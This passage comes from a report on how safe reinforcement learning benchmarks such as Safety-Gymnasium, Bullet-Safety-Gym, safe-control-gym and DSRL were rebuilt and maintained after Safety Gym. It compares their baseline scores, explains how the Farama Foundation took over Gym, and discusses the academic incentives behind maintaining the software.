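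| Method | SafePO: reward, cost | OmniSafe: reward, cost | OpenAI's code: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.3, 48.2 | 25.4 ± 5.4, 55.7 ± 35.6 | – |
| PPO-Lag | 12.5, 37.6 | 13.0 ± 7.0, 25.8 ± 35.0 | 17.4, 19.3 |
| TRPO-Lag | 19.0, 22.9 | 18.5 ± 3.8, 23.0 ± 8.5 | 17.1, 23.5 |
| CPO | 20.5, 27.4 | 20.5 ± 1.4, 28.8 ± 7.8 | 21.3, 49.8 |

SafePO and OmniSafe agree closely, which makes a simple mistake in one of them less likely. Their agreement is weaker evidence against a shared misreading, since the same people wrote both. Chance could account for much of the difference between SafePO's PPO-Lag and OpenAI's, a cost of 38 against 19, because the cost of PPO-Lag varies by 35 in OmniSafe. The cost of CPO varies far less, so the difference there, 27 against 50, probably reflects a real difference in the code or its settings.

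### The scoring against older libraries

Ji, Zhang and colleagues compared SafePO's scores with those of older code on ten environments, four for navigation and six for velocity, with a cost limit of 25. The older code came from safety-starter-agents, the original implementation of FOCOPS, a method from 2020, and *RL-Safety-Algorithms*, a library from Sven Gronauer's GitHub account. They report ten evaluation rounds "over 3 seeds", which could mean three seeds or more than three.

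They divide each method's reward by PPO's reward and its cost by the cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, PPO earns a reward of 26.32, while SafePO's PPO-Lag earns 12.46 at a cost of 37.62. PPO-Lag's normalised reward is therefore 12.46 / 26.32 = 0.47, and its normalised cost is 37.62 / 25 = 1.50. To score each method overall, they average its normalised rewards and costs over the ten environments, then divide the average reward by the average cost.

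The table gives these ratios. Its last column counts the environments in which each version stayed within the limit, based on the printed costs.

| Method | Code | Reward-to-cost ratio | Within the limit, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.56 | 6 |
| CPO | safety-starter-agents | 0.27 | 3 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.51 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.40 | 7 |
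| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.46 | 8 |
| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.64 | 7 |
| PPO-Lag | safety-starter-agents | 0.41 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.52 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | original code | 0.39 | 6 |

SafePO has the best ratio for every method, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matches or outperforms the existing versions. But judged by the last column, only its CPO is clearly better. Its TRPO-Lag keeps to the limit less often than either older version.

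The ratio is a poor measure because it rewards an agent for lowering its cost further when it is already within the limit. According to the table's caption, a lower cost is better only above the limit. On the Humanoid velocity task, TRPO-Lag in OpenAI's code earns 0.05 of PPO's reward at 0.01 of the permitted cost. The humanoid hardly moves, so it rarely breaks the speed limit, and its ratio is 5. In RL-Safety-Algorithms, the same method earns 0.71 of the reward at 0.79 of the permitted cost. This meets the benchmark's aim of earning reward within the cost limit, but the ratio is only 0.9.

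This flaw doesn't explain SafePO's lead, though. SafePO is still ahead if every cost within the limit counts as exactly 1, so that an agent gains nothing by doing less. It scores 0.40 against 0.31 for PPO-Lag, and 0.42 against 0.25 and 0.16 for CPO. The mix of tasks matters more, because SafePO's overall lead comes from the six velocity tasks. On the four navigation tasks, OpenAI's PPO-Lag has both higher reward and lower cost, averaging 0.34 of PPO's reward at 0.73 of the permitted cost, while SafePO's averages 0.28 at 0.92.

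Safety Gym had no velocity tasks, so OpenAI never tuned its code for them. RL-Safety-Algorithms was also run on unfamiliar tasks here, since according to its README it was tested on a different set of environments, Bullet-Safety-Gym. On Humanoid, all three constrained methods in OpenAI's library earn only 5% to 7% of PPO's reward, so the cause is probably something they share and not the way any of them handles cost. According to SourcePulse's summary of the library, its PPO does not normalise observations or rewards (rescale them to a standard range). PPO earns about 9,100 on Humanoid and 26 on PointGoal1, so code that can handle PointGoal1's rewards might well fail with Humanoid's.

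### Reproduction or new baseline

A program that reproduces an old baseline should get the old score, within the variation between random seeds. If it scores clearly better, something has changed, and researchers who use it are comparing their work with a different baseline under the same name. By this standard SafePO's CPO is a new baseline, because its ratio is roughly double that of the version in OpenAI's library.

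The team can fairly answer that it set out to be faithful to the original papers. OpenAI's program is only one implementation of the method in the CPO paper. If it left out a useful step or had poor settings, matching its score would mean copying those faults. Strong baselines also help the field, because a new method can look impressive just by beating a badly tuned old one.

This defence is more convincing for CPO than for PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. OmniSafe's README cites the 2019 paper by Ray and colleagues as the source of both Lagrangian methods, and safety-starter-agents is the code for that paper. There is no earlier description to appeal to, and SafePO's README lists that TensorFlow 1 code as official. Where SafePO's PPO-Lag differs from OpenAI's, a researcher who wants the 2019 baseline should presumably prefer OpenAI's.

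The rebuilt code reproduces one of the main findings from 2019, that Lagrangian methods keep cost within the limit better than CPO does. On the 20 easier navigation tasks in SafePO's results, PPO-Lag stays within the limit on 14 and CPO on 8. Some of these successes mean little, such as DoggoGoal1, where PPO-Lag has no cost because the robot earns only 0.05 of PPO's reward. Still, agreement on which method is safer is probably more important than agreement on exact scores.

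The baseline's exact scores can determine whether a new method looks like an improvement. Suppose the method earns a reward of 15 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 24. It would beat SafePO's PPO-Lag, which earns 12.5 at a cost of 37.6, on both reward and safety, but it would lose on both to OpenAI's PPO-Lag, which earns about 17.4 at a cost of 19.3. A paper would label either baseline "PPO-Lag", so readers could tell which one it used only if it named the library.

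## What teams in Munich, Toronto and Pittsburgh did instead

Three other university teams built benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning after Safety Gym, and none tried to keep OpenAI's code running. At the Technical University of Munich, Sven Gronauer wrote similar tasks for a free physics engine. A robotics lab at the University of Toronto designed a new suite that control theorists could use too. A team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh recorded data in environments that others had built. The Munich and Toronto repositories date from March and August 2021, so both predate anything in the Peking University family.

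### Munich: similar tasks on a free physics engine

Gronauer (2022) used PyBullet, the Python package for the free Bullet physics engine, instead of MuJoCo because of MuJoCo's licence. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, he argues that researchers need free and open software to reproduce and compare each other's results. He says in a footnote that his original motive was most frameworks' dependence on "proprietary software like MuJoCo". Researchers without a MuJoCo licence could not run Safety Gym, no matter how well OpenAI maintained it.

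That reason no longer applied by the time he published. According to the same footnote, in a report dated 24 January 2022, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the source code in 2022. The Peking University team opened its Safety-Gymnasium repository a year later and could therefore keep MuJoCo and replace only mujoco-py.

Bullet-Safety-Gym has 16 environments, one for each pairing of four robots with four tasks. Ball moves on a plane under a force that the agent chooses, Car is a four-wheeled model of the MIT Racecar, Drone is a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors), and Ant walks on four legs. Gronauer collected most of the tasks from earlier papers:

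- Circle, from the 2017 paper on CPO, is the task that Safety-Gymnasium later included too.
- In Gather, the robot collects green apples and avoids red bombs. It receives reward and cost only when it touches one of them.
- Reach is close to Safety Gym's Goal task. Some obstacles are solid, and the robot can pass through others at a cost.
- In Run, it runs along an avenue and incurs a cost for crossing the edges or exceeding a speed limit.

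The cost limit is 25 for Circle and Run, 10 for most of the Reach tasks and 0.2 for Gather. If hitting a bomb adds 1 to the cost, the Gather limit allows the robot to hit an average of one bomb every five episodes.

Ray and colleagues had counted the harm an agent does throughout training, but Gronauer scores only the finished agent. He argues that engineers can train a robot in simulation, where accidents are harmless, and put it into the real world once it is safe.

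He kept the algorithms in a separate repository, RL-Safety-Algorithms, one of the older libraries that the Peking University team later compared with SafePO. The repository's training program works with any environment that follows the Gym convention, according to its README, so people can use the algorithms without the environments.

His results complicate the finding that CPO tends to break its cost limit. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO each stayed within the limit on 13 of the 16 tasks, though the Lagrangian method usually earned more reward. Gronauer points to a difference in exploration noise, the random variation that makes an agent try new actions. Ray and colleagues kept it constant, whereas he reduced it steadily to zero during training.

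But he also tried nine combinations of settings for each of the two methods and reported the best one for each task. No single combination worked on every task. His figures therefore show the methods' performance after tuning, and a researcher who uses default settings should expect worse results. On the Reach task with Car, even tuning didn't help much, since no constrained method earned more than 4% of the reward of unconstrained TRPO.

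Gronauer is the report's only author. He thanks two people for help with parts of the implementation and Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research for funding the project.

### The notice that points to Safety-Gymnasium

Gronauer's README now opens with the status "Archive (code is provided as-is)" and links to two "actively maintained" alternatives, Safety-Gymnasium and Toronto's safe-control-gym. The notice has no date, but Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet-Safety-Gym* narrows it down. Gronauer must have added the notice between 27 January 2023, when the Peking University team created the Safety-Gymnasium repository, and 7 July 2023, when he last pushed to his own. That was months before Ji and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS.

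Gronauer's link referred users to Safety-Gymnasium, but he did not transfer the code, and the Peking University team did not commit to supporting his environments. Safety-Gymnasium has versions of Circle, Run and Reach, but no Gather task and no drone. Scores from Bullet-Safety-Gym don't carry over because the physics engine, robots and cost limits differ.

Gronauer's notice names an alternative in one sentence, so it is more useful to users who need a replacement than OpenAI's archive notice on Safety Gym, which names none. He may also have had little to hand over, since Ecosyste.ms counts 62 stars and only five commits, by three people. The repository was not read-only when Ecosyste.ms recorded it, so users could still report faults, though his notice gives them little reason to expect an answer.

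### Toronto: a new suite for two research communities

Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers both try to make robots behave safely. Control theorists usually derive a controller from equations for how the robot moves, while a reinforcement learning agent typically starts without those equations. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) wanted to compare the two approaches on the same robots but found no reusable open-source tool for doing so. All seven authors were at the University of Toronto's Dynamic Systems Lab.

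Yuan and colleagues' suite simulates a quadrotor that moves in one or two dimensions and a cart that balances a pole. The robot has to either hold a position or follow a path. They also chose PyBullet, partly because MuJoCo was "not yet a fully open-source project", so MuJoCo's licence influenced the design of at least two academic benchmarks.

What Safety Gym lacks is what they call symbolic dynamics: the environment gives the controller the robot's equations of motion in a form that a program can manipulate. For the one-dimensional quadrotor the equation is:

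$$\ddot z=\frac{T}{m}-g$$

Here $\ddot z$ is the vertical acceleration, $T$ is the total thrust of the rotors, $m$ is the mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A controller that has this equation can compute the thrust needed to hover, $mg$, while an agent without it has to find that thrust by trial and error.

The equation helps only if it is accurate, so users can also randomise the robot's mass, add noise to the sensors or motor commands, and push the robot with a simulated wind. If a quadrotor's mass is 10% higher than the value in the equation, the thrust calculated to make it hover leaves it accelerating downwards at about 0.9 metres per second squared, and it sinks almost half a metre in the first second. A method that relies on the equation has to detect and correct this error.

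Constraints take a different form too. Safety Gym limits the average cost per episode, whereas Yuan and colleagues write each constraint as a condition on every step:

$$c^j(x_i,u_i)\le 0\quad\text{for every step } i$$

Here $x_i$ is the robot's state, such as its position, and $u_i$ is the command it receives, so a user can limit motor thrust as well as position. The hypothetical robot from the first section spent 24 steps per episode inside hazards, which satisfied Safety Gym's limit of 25, but under this definition it would break the constraint 24 times per episode. The environment reports each violation, so a researcher who prefers the older definition can still add them up.

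The team could hardly have achieved all this by continuing Safety Gym. Doggo has twelve joints and repeatedly hits the ground, and its equations of motion are much longer than a quadrotor's. With simple robots, Yuan and colleagues could also include standard engineering controllers alongside PPO and examine how much more data an agent needs when it lacks the equations. A new suite is also easier to present as research. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a work in the University of Toronto's repository, lists safe-control-gym among its contributions and uses it to test constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer.

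The new suites broke with earlier work. The controllers that Ecosyste.ms lists for *safe-control-gym* include PPO but neither CPO nor the Lagrangian methods, so most of the baselines from 2019 are missing. Researchers who developed a method on Safety Gym would have to add those themselves, and they could learn little from a good result on a quadrotor about a robot that drives between hazards. Each new suite also makes it harder to tell which method is best, the problem that Ray and colleagues wanted to solve. Gronauer evidently anticipated this objection, because he titled a section of his README "Yet another Gym?"

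The Toronto lab has maintained its suite better than most. According to RepositoryStats' *safe-control-gym*, the lab released version 1.0.0 on 21 October 2024 and had closed 49 issues by early 2025, with four still open. Ecosyste.ms lists 435 commits by 17 people, with the last push on 1 May 2025. The README links to the exact versions used in two of the lab's papers, so readers can reproduce the published results even as the main version changes.

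The project continued after its leader moved to another university. Angela Schoellig, who heads the lab, left Toronto for Munich in 2022, according to her Technical University of Munich biography. Her group now works at both universities, and by July 2026 the repository was in the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab's account, with 901 stars and 163 forks.

### Pittsburgh: recorded data from other teams' suites

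A car cannot learn by trial and error on public roads, so offline reinforcement learning trains it on recordings of earlier drives. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) write that the existing collections of recordings had no safety constraints, so they made their own.

Eight of the eleven authors were at Carnegie Mellon and three at Google DeepMind. The US National Science Foundation funded the work, as did DeepMind through an unrestricted grant. DeepMind had archived its own safety benchmark, ai-safety-gridworlds, four months before the team submitted the paper.

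The team released three packages. FSRL trains the agents that produce the recordings, DSRL distributes the recordings together with the environments, and OSRL contains the offline algorithms. There is one dataset for each of 38 tasks:

| Suite | Tasks | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | MuJoCo |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Bullet |
| MetaDrive, a driving simulator | 9 | Panda3D |

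To make a dataset, Liu and colleagues trained several agents on the same task with different cost limits, so that some behaved cautiously and others recklessly. They recorded the episodes and removed many that had nearly the same reward and cost as others, leaving more than 75,000. Users can make the data harder to learn from, for example by deleting episodes with high reward and low cost or relabelling some dangerous episodes as safe and successful.

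The team then tested seven algorithms with three cost limits and three random seeds each, which took over 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours. One fairly simple method, an agent that copied only the safe recordings, stayed within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks but earned little reward. The team's own Constrained Decision Transformer earned more on most tasks, but by their published costs it exceeded the limit on 17 of the 38. Liu and colleagues still favour it, crediting it with higher rewards "while maintaining safety".

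In the paper, the team promises a "long-term plan" to update the datasets, correct faults and support users. In August 2026, the *DSRL* repository on GitHub had 28 commits and 136 stars. The table compares the three teams' choices.

| Team | Choice | What it kept from earlier benchmarks | State of the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Similar tasks on a free engine | Task designs | Archived in 2023, with a referral |
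| Toronto | A new suite | The Gym convention | Version 1.0.0 in 2024, last recorded push in May 2025 |
| Pittsburgh | Recordings from existing suites | Whole environments | Available, 28 commits by August 2026 |

### When an underlying suite changes or stops

Recordings don't change, but researchers still have to run the trained agent in a live environment to measure its reward and cost. If someone alters the environment, researchers end up training the agent on recordings of one robot and testing it on another.

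The scoring can go wrong in the same way. DSRL converts rewards to a scale on which 0 is the lowest reward on record for the task and 1 is the highest. If those rewards are 5 and 25, an agent that earns 20 scores (20 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.75. If a new version of the suite then makes the robot steadier and the same agent earns 22, its score rises to 0.85, though it has learned nothing new.

Gronauer's version of Bullet-Safety-Gym follows the older Gym convention, while Zuxin Liu, the Pittsburgh paper's first author, has a fork that follows the newer one. The Bullet-Safety-Gym package on PyPI links to Liu's fork and requires Gymnasium. Gronauer refers his users to Peking University and Toronto, but Liu, in Pittsburgh, kept Gronauer's code usable. Liu needed it for eight of the 38 datasets, and Gronauer's MIT licence allowed him to copy it.

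The fork also changed the Drone Run task. Its changelog, as copied by the software-security service Safety CLI, says the "skip frame" setting was changed to 2 to make training more stable. This setting normally determines how many steps the simulator runs for each action. Changing it alters how far the drone can move between actions, so results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

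All eight Bullet tasks also have shorter episodes in the Pittsburgh datasets than in Gronauer's report. The Run task with Ant, for example, lasts up to 1,000 steps in the report but 200 in the datasets. If each unsafe step costs 1, a cost limit of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode but 12.5% of a 200-step one. It is unclear whether Liu shortened the episodes or Gronauer's released code already differed from his report.

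Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect between suites. Many of their algorithms exceeded the cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks but not in the almost identical ones in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They suggest that Bullet-Safety-Gym's shorter episodes make training easier. The cost limits also differed in these tests, so episode length may not be the whole explanation.

For driving, DSRL's installation instructions on GitHub point to a separate copy of MetaDrive on a personal account. Changes to the original simulator, including repairs, therefore won't reach DSRL's users unless someone copies them over.

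The team has less control over Safety-Gymnasium, which accounts for 21 of the 38 tasks and about two thirds of the recorded episodes. DSRL automatically installs this Peking University package, which requires exact versions of MuJoCo, Gymnasium and pygame. A researcher whose other software needs a newer version of any of these will have trouble installing DSRL, and only the Peking University team can release a fix under the original name.

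If that team stops maintaining the suite, Liu and colleagues could fork it, as Liu did with Bullet-Safety-Gym, but they would have to maintain a much larger program. Without a fork, researchers could still download the recordings and train agents on them. But once Safety-Gymnasium no longer ran on their computers, they could not measure how often those agents did something unsafe.

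## Gymnasium: a maintainer outside the university

Safety Gym's successors all came from university research groups. But volunteers took over Gym, the general interface on which OpenAI built Safety Gym, and later set up a non-profit, the Farama Foundation. Gym's history is a useful test of whether a university team is the natural choice to take over software that a lab stops maintaining.

### How Gym left OpenAI

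OpenAI released Gym in 2016 but put few resources into it afterwards, and maintenance had stopped by late 2020, according to the Farama Foundation's launch announcement (2022). Gym was nevertheless the most used reinforcement learning library in the world. By October 2022, people had installed it more than 43 million times, and over 32,000 projects on GitHub used it.

In early 2021, OpenAI gave control of the Gym repository to the developers of PettingZoo, a counterpart to Gym for environments with several agents. Thirteen contributors had already spent a year standardising or creating about 60 environments for PettingZoo. When the developers took over Gym, it often failed to install correctly. They fixed bugs, removed dependencies on obsolete software and wrote Gym's first full documentation website.

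Gymnasium also splits Gym's end-of-episode flag into "terminated" and "truncated". Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain why the distinction matters in *Gymnasium*. Many training methods estimate how much reward still lies ahead. That estimate should be zero if the task is over, but if a time limit cut the episode short, it should include what the agent would have earned by carrying on. In their example, a racing agent whose task ends at the finish line can cross it at a speed that would make it crash just afterwards, whereas an agent that expects to keep racing has to drive more safely.

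The same reasoning applies to cost. Suppose a robot is inside a hazard when its episode reaches the limit of 1,000 steps, and it needs ten more steps to get out. A program that treats the time limit as the end of the task records a future cost of 0 instead of about 10, and so underestimates the cost of hazards.

The new maintainers added a converter for environments with the old interface, such as Safety Gym's, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*. But the converter could not help anyone who could not install mujoco-py.

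On 25 October 2022, the team announced the Farama Foundation and moved its work from OpenAI's repository to Gymnasium, a fork of Gym. It said it wanted a neutral organisation to maintain an interface the whole field depended on, and that it needed "additional permissions" for a better development and release process. The announcement doesn't specify which permissions the team had lacked.

The foundation also argued that when one person or company owns an environment, maintenance stops if that person burns out or the company closes. It considered forks a poor remedy, because researchers can compare results only if they all use the same version. Gymnasium was a fork, but the foundation understood that OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further, so it did not expect users to split between the two. Gymnasium 0.26.2 was identical to Gym 0.26.2 apart from its name, and most users could switch by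 changing one line of code. Gym's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, now includes a request that they do so.

### Who the maintainers are

Gym's old website credits Gymnasium to "the original Gym team", but this can only mean the people who took over in 2021. OpenAI's 2016 paper on Gym has seven authors, none of whom is among the 16 on the Gymnasium paper.

In its announcement, the foundation thanks the 2021 team but doesn't list its members or say which were students. Jordan Terry, who runs the foundation, was the first author of the PettingZoo paper and presumably played a leading part. Mark Towers, Gymnasium's project manager, is the clearest case of a student. He finished his PhD at the University of Southampton in 2025, so he was still a doctoral student when the team released version 1.0 in October 2024.

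The Farama Foundation's *Team* page lists 19 people, 13 of them with a university beside their name, but doesn't separate students from staff. The list is probably somewhat out of date, since the foundation's *About* page gives 12 core members. Still, Gymnasium evidently depends on academics too. They come from many universities, none of which owns the project, so Towers could finish his degree without Gymnasium needing a new host organization. He was still contributing changes to the version released in April 2026.

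### How the foundation organises the work

Each project has a named manager, and the Farama Foundation's *Project Standards* set common rules. Developers can change the main copy of the code only through a pull request, a proposed change that others can review. Terry, Towers and a third member, Marek Wydmuch, must all be owners of every Farama package on PyPI, so that the foundation keeps control of a package if its main maintainer disappears.

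Safety-Gymnasium has four maintainers on PyPI, according to Ecosyste.ms, so new releases don't depend on one person's password. But the four probably belong to the same research group, so they may move on to another subject at about the same time.

The standards also require maintainers to warn users before a breaking change whenever possible. The team published a first trial version of Gymnasium 1.0 in February 2024, a second in May and the final version in October, which gave other projects eight months to prepare. It waited even longer to remove the old robot environments that needed mujoco-py. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the team removed them in June 2025, three years after replacements became available, because mujoco-py was holding up support for Python 3.13. The old environments are still available in a separate package, Gymnasium-Robotics.

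When a change affects how an environment behaves, the maintainers also raise the version number in its name. In Pusher, for example, a robot arm pushes an object whose density was set lower than that of air, which began to cause trouble with MuJoCo 3. The team blocked Pusher-v4 from running with the new simulator and corrected the object in v5, so researchers can tell which physics a published score refers to. The Peking University team uses the same numbering and moved its speed-limit tasks from v0 to v1. A research group can adopt most of these practices, but no outside body holds it to them.

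The Farama Foundation has much less money than its role might suggest. In 2022, it said that volunteers had done all the work so far, and it asked for donations to employ its main developers. In June 2024, its GitHub sponsorship page listed nine sponsors and monthly tiers from $10 to $200. Even if all nine gave $200, the total of $1,800 a month would not pay for a full-time engineer, though organisations could also give through a separate scheme. The foundation thanked a company called Wispr for its support in late 2025, and it still asks for donations to fund full-time engineering.

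It also relies on a few people for much of the work, despite having more than 800 contributors. Ecosyste.ms counts 280 commits to Gymnasium-Robotics by mid-2024. Rodrigo de Lazcano and Kallinteris Andreas made 164 of them, or 59%.

### What upstream changes cost Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium uses Gymnasium's code but also returns a cost at each step, so its team has to adapt any Gymnasium component that doesn't handle one. This was necessary from the first releases, because Gymnasium's component for automatically restarting an environment at the end of an episode did not pass on the cost. The team fixed this in version 0.1.1, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*.

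According to the same release history, the team moved to Gymnasium 0.28.1 in version 0.3.0. The dependency list on Ecosyste.ms still gives 0.26.3, but it may be out of date. Both versions predate Gymnasium 1.0, which came out more than a year after Safety-Gymnasium's latest release. Safety CLI dates that release to August 2023.

Automatic restarting is a good example of what the team would face in an upgrade. Researchers usually speed up training by running many copies of an environment together, in what Gymnasium calls a vector environment. The copies finish their episodes at different times, so each has to restart without waiting for the rest. Gymnasium 1.0 changed when the restart happens. The table shows what one copy returns if its episode ends at step 1,000.

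| Call | Before Gymnasium 1.0 | Gymnasium 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | First observation of the new episode, with the final observation of the old one inside `info` | Final observation of the old episode |
| Next call | Result of the first action in the new episode | First observation of the new episode |

The development team found the old method inefficient and awkward because a training program had to retrieve the final observation from `info`. Under the new rule, one call only restarts the copy, and the training program must exclude that call from its calculations.

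Safety-Gymnasium has its own vector environments, which return a cost. To follow the new rule, its team would have to return the last step's cost with the final observation and a cost of 0 on the restart. Training programs would also need changes, because one written for the old rule would treat the restart as an ordinary step, in which a robot inside a hazard jumps to a new starting position with a cost of 0. In 1,000-step episodes, this adds only one false step per episode, so the program would keep running and the researcher might never notice.

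The team would also have to adapt to other changes in 1.0. Gymnasium's developers renamed the component for automatic restarts, separated vector environments from ordinary ones in the code and removed six functions from the general vector interface. In June 2025, they dropped support for Python 3.8 and 3.9. The Peking University team recommends Python 3.8 in its installation instructions and rules out 3.11. Even if the exact version requirement did not already make the two packages incompatible, only Python 3.10 would suit both.

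In RLlib, a much larger training library, the upgrade took more than five months. The developer sven1977 (2024) opened the pull request *Upgrade to gymnasium 1.0.0* on 14 May 2024 and merged it on 28 October, after 45 commits. That time overstates the work that Gymnasium alone caused, because the pull request also upgraded several other packages and the developer had to wait for the final version of Gymnasium.

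Waiting to upgrade can also save work. Some users needed the old restart behaviour, and the foundation restored it as an option in version 1.1, in February 2025. Waiting four months instead of upgrading in October let a project keep that behaviour without adapting to the new rule. Requiring an exact version protects a small team from such reversals, but the other changes accumulate, and whoever eventually upgrades Safety-Gymnasium will have to handle them all at once.

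### Safety environments and the foundation

The Farama Foundation has not adopted Safety-Gymnasium or any other environment made specifically for safe reinforcement learning. The closest of the 23 projects on its *Projects* page is probably MO-Gymnasium, for agents with several objectives, which could include safety.

The Farama Foundation's *External Environments* lists safety environments made by others, including Safety-Gymnasium and Toronto's safe-control-gym, but the foundation warns that it does not maintain these projects and cannot guarantee that they work. Developers can ask to add their own environments, and a listing gives them publicity but no promise of support. An older edition, the Farama Foundation's *Third-Party Environments*, still had safe-control-gym among the projects that used Gym, so the Toronto lab has apparently switched to Gymnasium since then. The foundation's *Third-party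 environments* page for ViZDoom, its project based on the game Doom, also links to HASARD, an outside benchmark for safe agents that learn from images.

The only direct contribution to Safety-Gymnasium that can be traced to the foundation comes from Towers. Ecosyste.ms lists two pull requests to the project from his GitHub account but doesn't include their contents.

There is no sign of a public proposal for the Farama Foundation to take over Safety-Gymnasium. A private one is possible, since the foundation asks developers on its *Submit Projects* page to apply by email. It also says there that it generally wants projects that meet most of its standards and are already widely used or clearly important to the field.

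Safety-Gymnasium would have trouble meeting the requirement to support the latest stable version of Gymnasium. It also has a fairly small audience, with 718 downloads in a month on Ecosyste.ms, compared with 4,693 for Gymnasium-Robotics in mid-2024. The Toronto suite uses PyBullet, which the foundation considers unmaintained and tells its projects to replace.

These criteria favour software like Gym, which tens of thousands of projects needed and whose owner was willing to hand it over. Safety Gym had a far smaller audience, and OpenAI is not known to have offered it to anyone. A research group working on safe reinforcement learning has its own reason to repair such a benchmark, because it needs a place to test its methods.

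## What maintainers gain in papers, citations and influence

In a footnote to the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University say they hope to "give back to the entire RL community". That may well be sincere, but academics who spend months on a lab's abandoned software usually need something in return, which might be tools for their own research, publications, or influence on what other researchers do.

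The team took on the work partly because of its own research. The best explanation for why it built so much more than a repaired Safety Gym is that it wanted to publish. It probably gained some influence too, but most of its public recognition has been for later work on language models.

### A place to test the team's own methods

Members of the team had published safe reinforcement learning methods before they released any of the rebuilt software. In 2021, Yaodong Yang, who leads the group, co-wrote one paper on MACPO, which extends CPO to several agents, each with its own cost limits, and another on HAPPO, which trains cooperating agents without considering cost. In 2022, Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai co-wrote the paper on CUP, a single-agent method designed to avoid some of CPO's approximations.

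MACPO could not be tested on Safety Gym, which has no multi-agent tasks. Safety-Gymnasium includes them, and its pair of robot hands comes from another project that Yang co-wrote. In late 2023, members of the team released SafeDreamer, a method that can learn from either sensor readings or camera images, both of which Safety-Gymnasium provides.

The team also needed code for older methods to compare with its own, so sharing that code would have taken fairly little extra work. The team opened the SafePO repository in June 2022, the year of the CUP paper.

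However, the team had published MACPO and CUP without Safety-Gymnasium. A group that only wants a working simulator can patch the old one without releasing the changes. It doesn't need tutorials, a documentation website or results for 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

### A conference paper for the environments

NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because reviewers in the main track concentrate on algorithms, analysis and applications. The call for papers (NeurIPS, 2023) lists reinforcement learning environments among the suitable subjects, and accepted papers appear in the official proceedings. Researchers who publish an environment suite can therefore get the same kind of credit as those who publish a new training method.

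NeurIPS decided quickly, answering on 21 September 2023, 15 weeks after the 7 June submission deadline. Ji, Zhang and colleagues presented their paper on 14 December, according to the conference programme.

The track required open-source code, a licence and enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Reviewers also considered impact, originality and novelty, which gave the team a reason to do more than repair Safety Gym. If the team had only moved the 18 constrained environments to MuJoCo's own Python package and checked that the robots behaved as before, researchers with old results could have kept comparing scores. They might have preferred that version, but a reviewer could reasonably have asked what was new. The team could instead point to the robots, camera tasks, multi-agent tasks and library of algorithms it had added.

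This is an inference from the rules, since the team doesn't say it chose features to please reviewers. Some changes, such as the new physical parameters that stop Point and Car from oscillating, clearly had other reasons.

The paper covers both Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO, and the team's GitHub account, PKU-Alignment, labels both repositories "NeurIPS 2023". The 2023 call concentrates on data, benchmarks and the tools for working with them, so SafePO alone would have been a less obvious fit. A year later, NeurIPS explicitly encouraged submissions of open-source libraries. Combining the two also made scientific sense, because a new benchmark needs baseline scores and SafePO supplied them.

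### A journal paper for the algorithm library

The team published OmniSafe separately, in the open-source software track of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). A researcher who helped plan the track explained its purpose in a 2007 post on the blog Earning My Turns, *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR*. The researcher argued that resources follow academic recognition and citation, so machine-learning software needs a way to be peer-reviewed and cited to attract more resources.

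In the version online in January 2026, JMLR's *Machine Learning Open Source Software* asks for a description of up to four pages plus references, and most of the review concerns the software. Reviewers look for:

- installation instructions, tutorials and full documentation
- automatic tests that cover close to 100% of the code
- a comparison with earlier software that shows significant progress
- evidence of active users, such as the number of GitHub stars

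OmniSafe fits this list closely. It has tutorials, a reported test coverage of 97% and a table that compares it favourably with five other libraries. The team released it in October 2022, seven months before submitting the paper, so it had time to attract users. The match shows that the journal gives academic credit for work that an ordinary research paper would barely mention. It doesn't prove that the team designed OmniSafe for the journal, because good software often has these features anyway and the 2023 rules may have differed in detail.

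The review at JMLR took much longer than the one at NeurIPS. Ji, Zhou and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2023 and revised it 16 months later, in September 2024, the month JMLR published it. The article is six pages long, and two of those are mostly references. Joaquin Vanschoren, who edited it for JMLR, was also one of the three chairs of the 2023 NeurIPS track, the other venue that gave the team credit for its software.

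### No reward for upkeep after acceptance

NeurIPS asked authors how they would maintain their work, but neither its call nor its instructions to reviewers mention any later check that they did so. Its *2023 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Reviewer Guidelines* mention maintenance only under "Documentation", where reviewers judge whether a dataset's authors have described their plans in enough detail. For benchmarks, that item covers only reproducibility. Ji, Zhang and colleagues say that SafePO's documentation includes information on maintenance, so they had apparently considered the requirement.

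JMLR comes closer to rewarding upkeep. Its reviewers consider how easily new developers can contribute and whether the authors test the code automatically, ideally with several versions of its dependencies, both of which make maintenance easier. After acceptance, JMLR publishes a copy of the reviewed software but leaves the authors to maintain the project. Readers can use that copy to inspect what the reviewers saw, but it goes out of date, as Safety Gym did.

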